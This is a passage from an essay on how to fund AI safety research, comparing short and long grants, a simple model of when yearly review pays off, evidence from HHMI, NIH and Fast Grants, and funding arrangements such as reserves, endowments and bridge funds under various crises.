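Research at AI companies can go out of date just as fast. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies how models work internally. In April 2024, one of its two main goals was to apply sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to larger models. By March 2025 the company's researchers had made these tools a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A three-year grant awarded for the same work in April 2024 would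 still have had two years to run. But in April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research, so another funder might have wanted to continue the grant.

Donors can also start new work quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The funder says its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

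Fast Grants, a pandemic funding program, offers some evidence on the value of speed. In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, worried that NIH was moving too slowly on COVID-19 and launched the program. It raised more than $50 million and made its first awards in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2023). Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) describes a survey in which 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Recipients had reason to overstate the grants' effect, but speeding up COVID-19 research by even a few months mattered a great deal in 2020.

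### Work that takes years

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) quotes his later remark that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed to get the data in time. A yearly review would probably have stopped him, though it would also have stopped many unlikely projects that never worked.

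Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's may need similar patience, because some of it can't be tested until such systems exist. Training researchers also takes time. A doctorate often takes about five years, and a professor who can't count on funding for that long may not take on a student.

Long grants also make it easier to criticize a funder. If a group tests a company's models on a one-year grant from that company, it may have to publish an embarrassing result a month before the company decides whether to renew the grant. A group that has already received three years' money has less reason to fear losing its funding. But a grant's terms can limit research however long the grant lasts. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance, pays only for work on models that companies have already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety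 Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

### When yearly review is worth its cost

To compare the two approaches, suppose a team produces one unit of research in a year if its plan is still good and nothing interrupts it, and none if the plan has gone stale. Let q be the chance that a plan goes stale within a year. Let c be the share of a year's output that the team loses to reapplying and staff turnover if the funder reallocates its money every year.

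expected output if the team keeps its plan = 1 − q

expected output with yearly reallocation = 1 − c

Reallocation is better when q is greater than c. If c is 0.2, or about ten weeks' work, reallocation produces 0.8 units. Keeping the plan produces 0.9 units if q is 0.1, but only 0.6 if q is 0.4.

The same reasoning can suggest how long a grant should last. If the plan is good in its first year and the team pays the cost c once per grant, average yearly output over a grant of n years is:

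(1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ − c) ÷ n

With c at 0.2, this gives:

| Chance of going stale each year | 1-year grant | 2-year grant | 3-year grant | 5-year grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

At a 10% risk, a two-year grant does best, and a five-year grant does slightly worse than yearly grants. Tests of current AI models probably belong near the bottom of the table and mathematical theory nearer the top, so a single grant length is unlikely to suit the whole field.

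Nobody seems to have measured q for AI safety. ARIA abandoned the plan for £18 million of its £59 million, or about 31%, in a little under two years, which is roughly 17% a year. That is slightly below the example's break-even point of 20%, but ARIA's is only one program, and it is included here because it changed course. The value of c is also uncertain. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) finds that scientists use their time as if writing proposals had scientific value of its own, so reapplying may reduce research by less than the hours it takes. Staff turnover could do a small group much more harm.

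The model leaves out a lot. Stale research is rarely worthless, and reviewers sometimes stop good projects or replace them with worse ones. A team's skills build up over several years, and its independence has value beyond its output.

The most important omission is the team's ability to change its own plan. If it could switch without reapplying, losing a share s of the year's output only when its plan went stale, its expected output would be 1 − qs. With q at 0.4 and s at 0.25, that is 0.9, better than either keeping the plan or yearly reallocation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like this when it moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to more "pragmatic" interpretability. A funder that allows this has to trust the team to notice and admit that its plan has failed.

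### Evidence on longer and freer grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biomedical scientists that kind of freedom. In the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, it generally appointed them for five years, let them change projects, and gave two more years of funding to those it dropped. It dropped about 16% of the scientists after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. Only the second decision depended noticeably on what they had published.

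Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 of these investigators with 348 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for earlier achievements, they estimated that appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. The investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so yearly reviews would have missed the benefit.

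The institute's investigators published no more papers per dollar than researchers on NIH grants, so these results don't show that its funding was more cost-effective. Azoulay and colleagues also question how well the program could be expanded, since it chooses exceptional scientists and reviewing them takes a lot of other leading scientists' time.

The science blog Nintil argues that the comparison group was too weak. Before appointment, the institute's investigators had published 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the other scientists, and over their careers the ratio rose only to about 2.65. The career totals presumably include the early papers, so the ratio after appointment was probably higher than that. Still, the initial gap was so wide that statistical adjustment may not have removed it.

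The NIH grants in the study were also shorter than recent ones. Azoulay and colleagues put the typical grant at three years, but 80% of the 5,467 standard NIH grants awarded in 2015 ran for four or five years, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*. Matching NIH's current grant length would therefore not guarantee similar gains.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of length by offering American professors hypothetical grants of random size and duration. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. Professors of all ranks said they would work less hurriedly with longer grants. The effects were small. Realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, researchers would give up only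 about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year.

Hypothetical answers may understate what people would do with real money. But if the pattern holds for AI safety researchers, few of whom have tenure, an extra year of funding alone may not lead to bolder research. Secure jobs and permission to change projects could matter more.

### Ways to combine stability and flexibility

A multi-year grant with exit terms lets a donor stop funding work that is no longer useful without forcing the team to close immediately. For example, a donor could promise $1 million a year for four years, review the work after two, and give a year's notice if it wants to stop. If the project had failed by the review, the donor would spend $3 million in total instead of $4 million, and the staff would have a year to find another funder. The donor would still spend $1 million during the notice year on research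 it no longer wanted.

An operating reserve, money that a group saves for emergencies, covers late payments and short gaps between grants. A group that spends $1.2 million a year and saves $120,000 a year needs five years to save six months' costs. Some donors may see the reserve as a sign that the group doesn't need a grant.

An endowment can protect a group indefinitely, because the group spends only the investment returns. At a 4% payout, a $30 million endowment provides $1.2 million a year. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety organization, secured about $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It was planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. A donor who expects AI to transform society within a few years would probably rather fund the larger team now than an endowment. An endowment also makes it harder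 for anyone to close a group that has stopped doing useful work.

A bridge fund pays groups between grants, and it needs less money than separate reserves. If 20 groups each had a 10% chance every year of a six-month gap costing $600,000, separate reserves would tie up $12 million. A shared fund of $3 million could cover five gaps, which would be enough in about 99 years out of 100 if the gaps were independent. But if 12 of the groups relied on the same donor and that donor failed, they would need $7.2 million at once.

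The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a program that can support groups until its next regular funding round, but all the money comes from Jaan Tallinn. About 40 people can recommend "speculation grants" from a combined budget of about $20 million, sometimes within a week, although SFF sets no deadline. A grant counts toward what the group receives in the next round. If a group gets $50,000 early and is then recommended for $200,000 in the round, it receives another $150,000. If it is recommended for only $30,000, it keeps the full $50,000. The recommender's budget later rises or falls with the evaluators' rating of the grant, which discourages careless decisions.

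Rapid multi-donor funds avoid that dependence. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which began in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, pools money from several donors to respond quickly to new opportunities. It has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*.

These funds can themselves be short-lived. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, is closing. Its operator, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has its first full-time team but started with only about $1 million. Most of the new fund's grants will be below $150,000, and its starting money would pay for about seven of that size. It promises quick answers but did not set a target time at launch.

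Governments have two comparable arrangements. No-year appropriations let agencies keep unspent money when the next budget is late, though Congress may then provide less new money, as it has for nuclear nonproliferation. Multi-year settlements like Britain's let institutions plan further ahead but can leave less money for new needs. To keep some flexibility, Britain's science department has not allocated £3.1 billion of its £58.5 billion research budget for 2026 to 2030, according to CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025).

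### How the arrangements would handle three crises

| | Donor collapses | AI company changes strategy | New administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grant with exit terms | Unpaid years may be lost | Helps outside researchers if the terms bind the company | Agencies may end federal grants early |
| Operating reserve | Buys time unless the estate can reclaim the money | Helps outside groups, not company teams | Buys time |
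| Endowment | Strong protection if already paid and invested elsewhere | Pays salaries but can't restore access to models | Strong protection |
| Bridge fund | May run out if many groups share the donor | Can support researchers who leave | Too small for widespread federal cuts |
| Rapid multi-donor fund | Can respond quickly, but demand will rise | Can help former staff start new groups | Can rescue a few projects |
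| No-year appropriation | Little affected | Little affected | Money doesn't expire, but officials may withhold it |
| Multi-year settlement | Little affected | Little affected | New ministers can revise it |

A group with several funders should survive a donor's collapse better than one with a long commitment from a single donor, as FTX's unpaid grantees discovered. FAR.AI gives this as a reason for seeking diverse support, but its funders overlap. Its main supporters in 2025 included Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, and the AI Safety Fund has itself received money from Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Counting funders can therefore overstate how many separate donors a group relies on.

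When an AI company changes strategy, no outside arrangement can keep its safety team together, because the company's managers control the jobs and the computers. Flexible donors can help people who leave continue their work elsewhere. Coefficient's Project Tailwind looks for people to found ambitious safety projects, and Coefficient thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by founding one. Researchers who leave would still lose access to the company's unreleased models.

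Company money is more secure for outside researchers once it reaches an independent fund. The AI Safety Fund kept making grants after OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, and later gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants. But the fund lost some of its independence in 2025, when the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took it over. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

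A change of administration can affect many groups at once, and private donors can't replace federal money on that scale. The estimated $1.2 billion that NIH and National Science Foundation grantees lost in the terminations that began in 2025 is more than twice what private donors gave to AI safety that year. In the study of late NIH renewals, laboratories with more than one NIH grant had no measurable changes in staff employment, as the Good Science Project notes. Those laboratories had one late payment while others continued, but a second grant would offer no protection if a new administration ended all of a laboratory's federal grants together.
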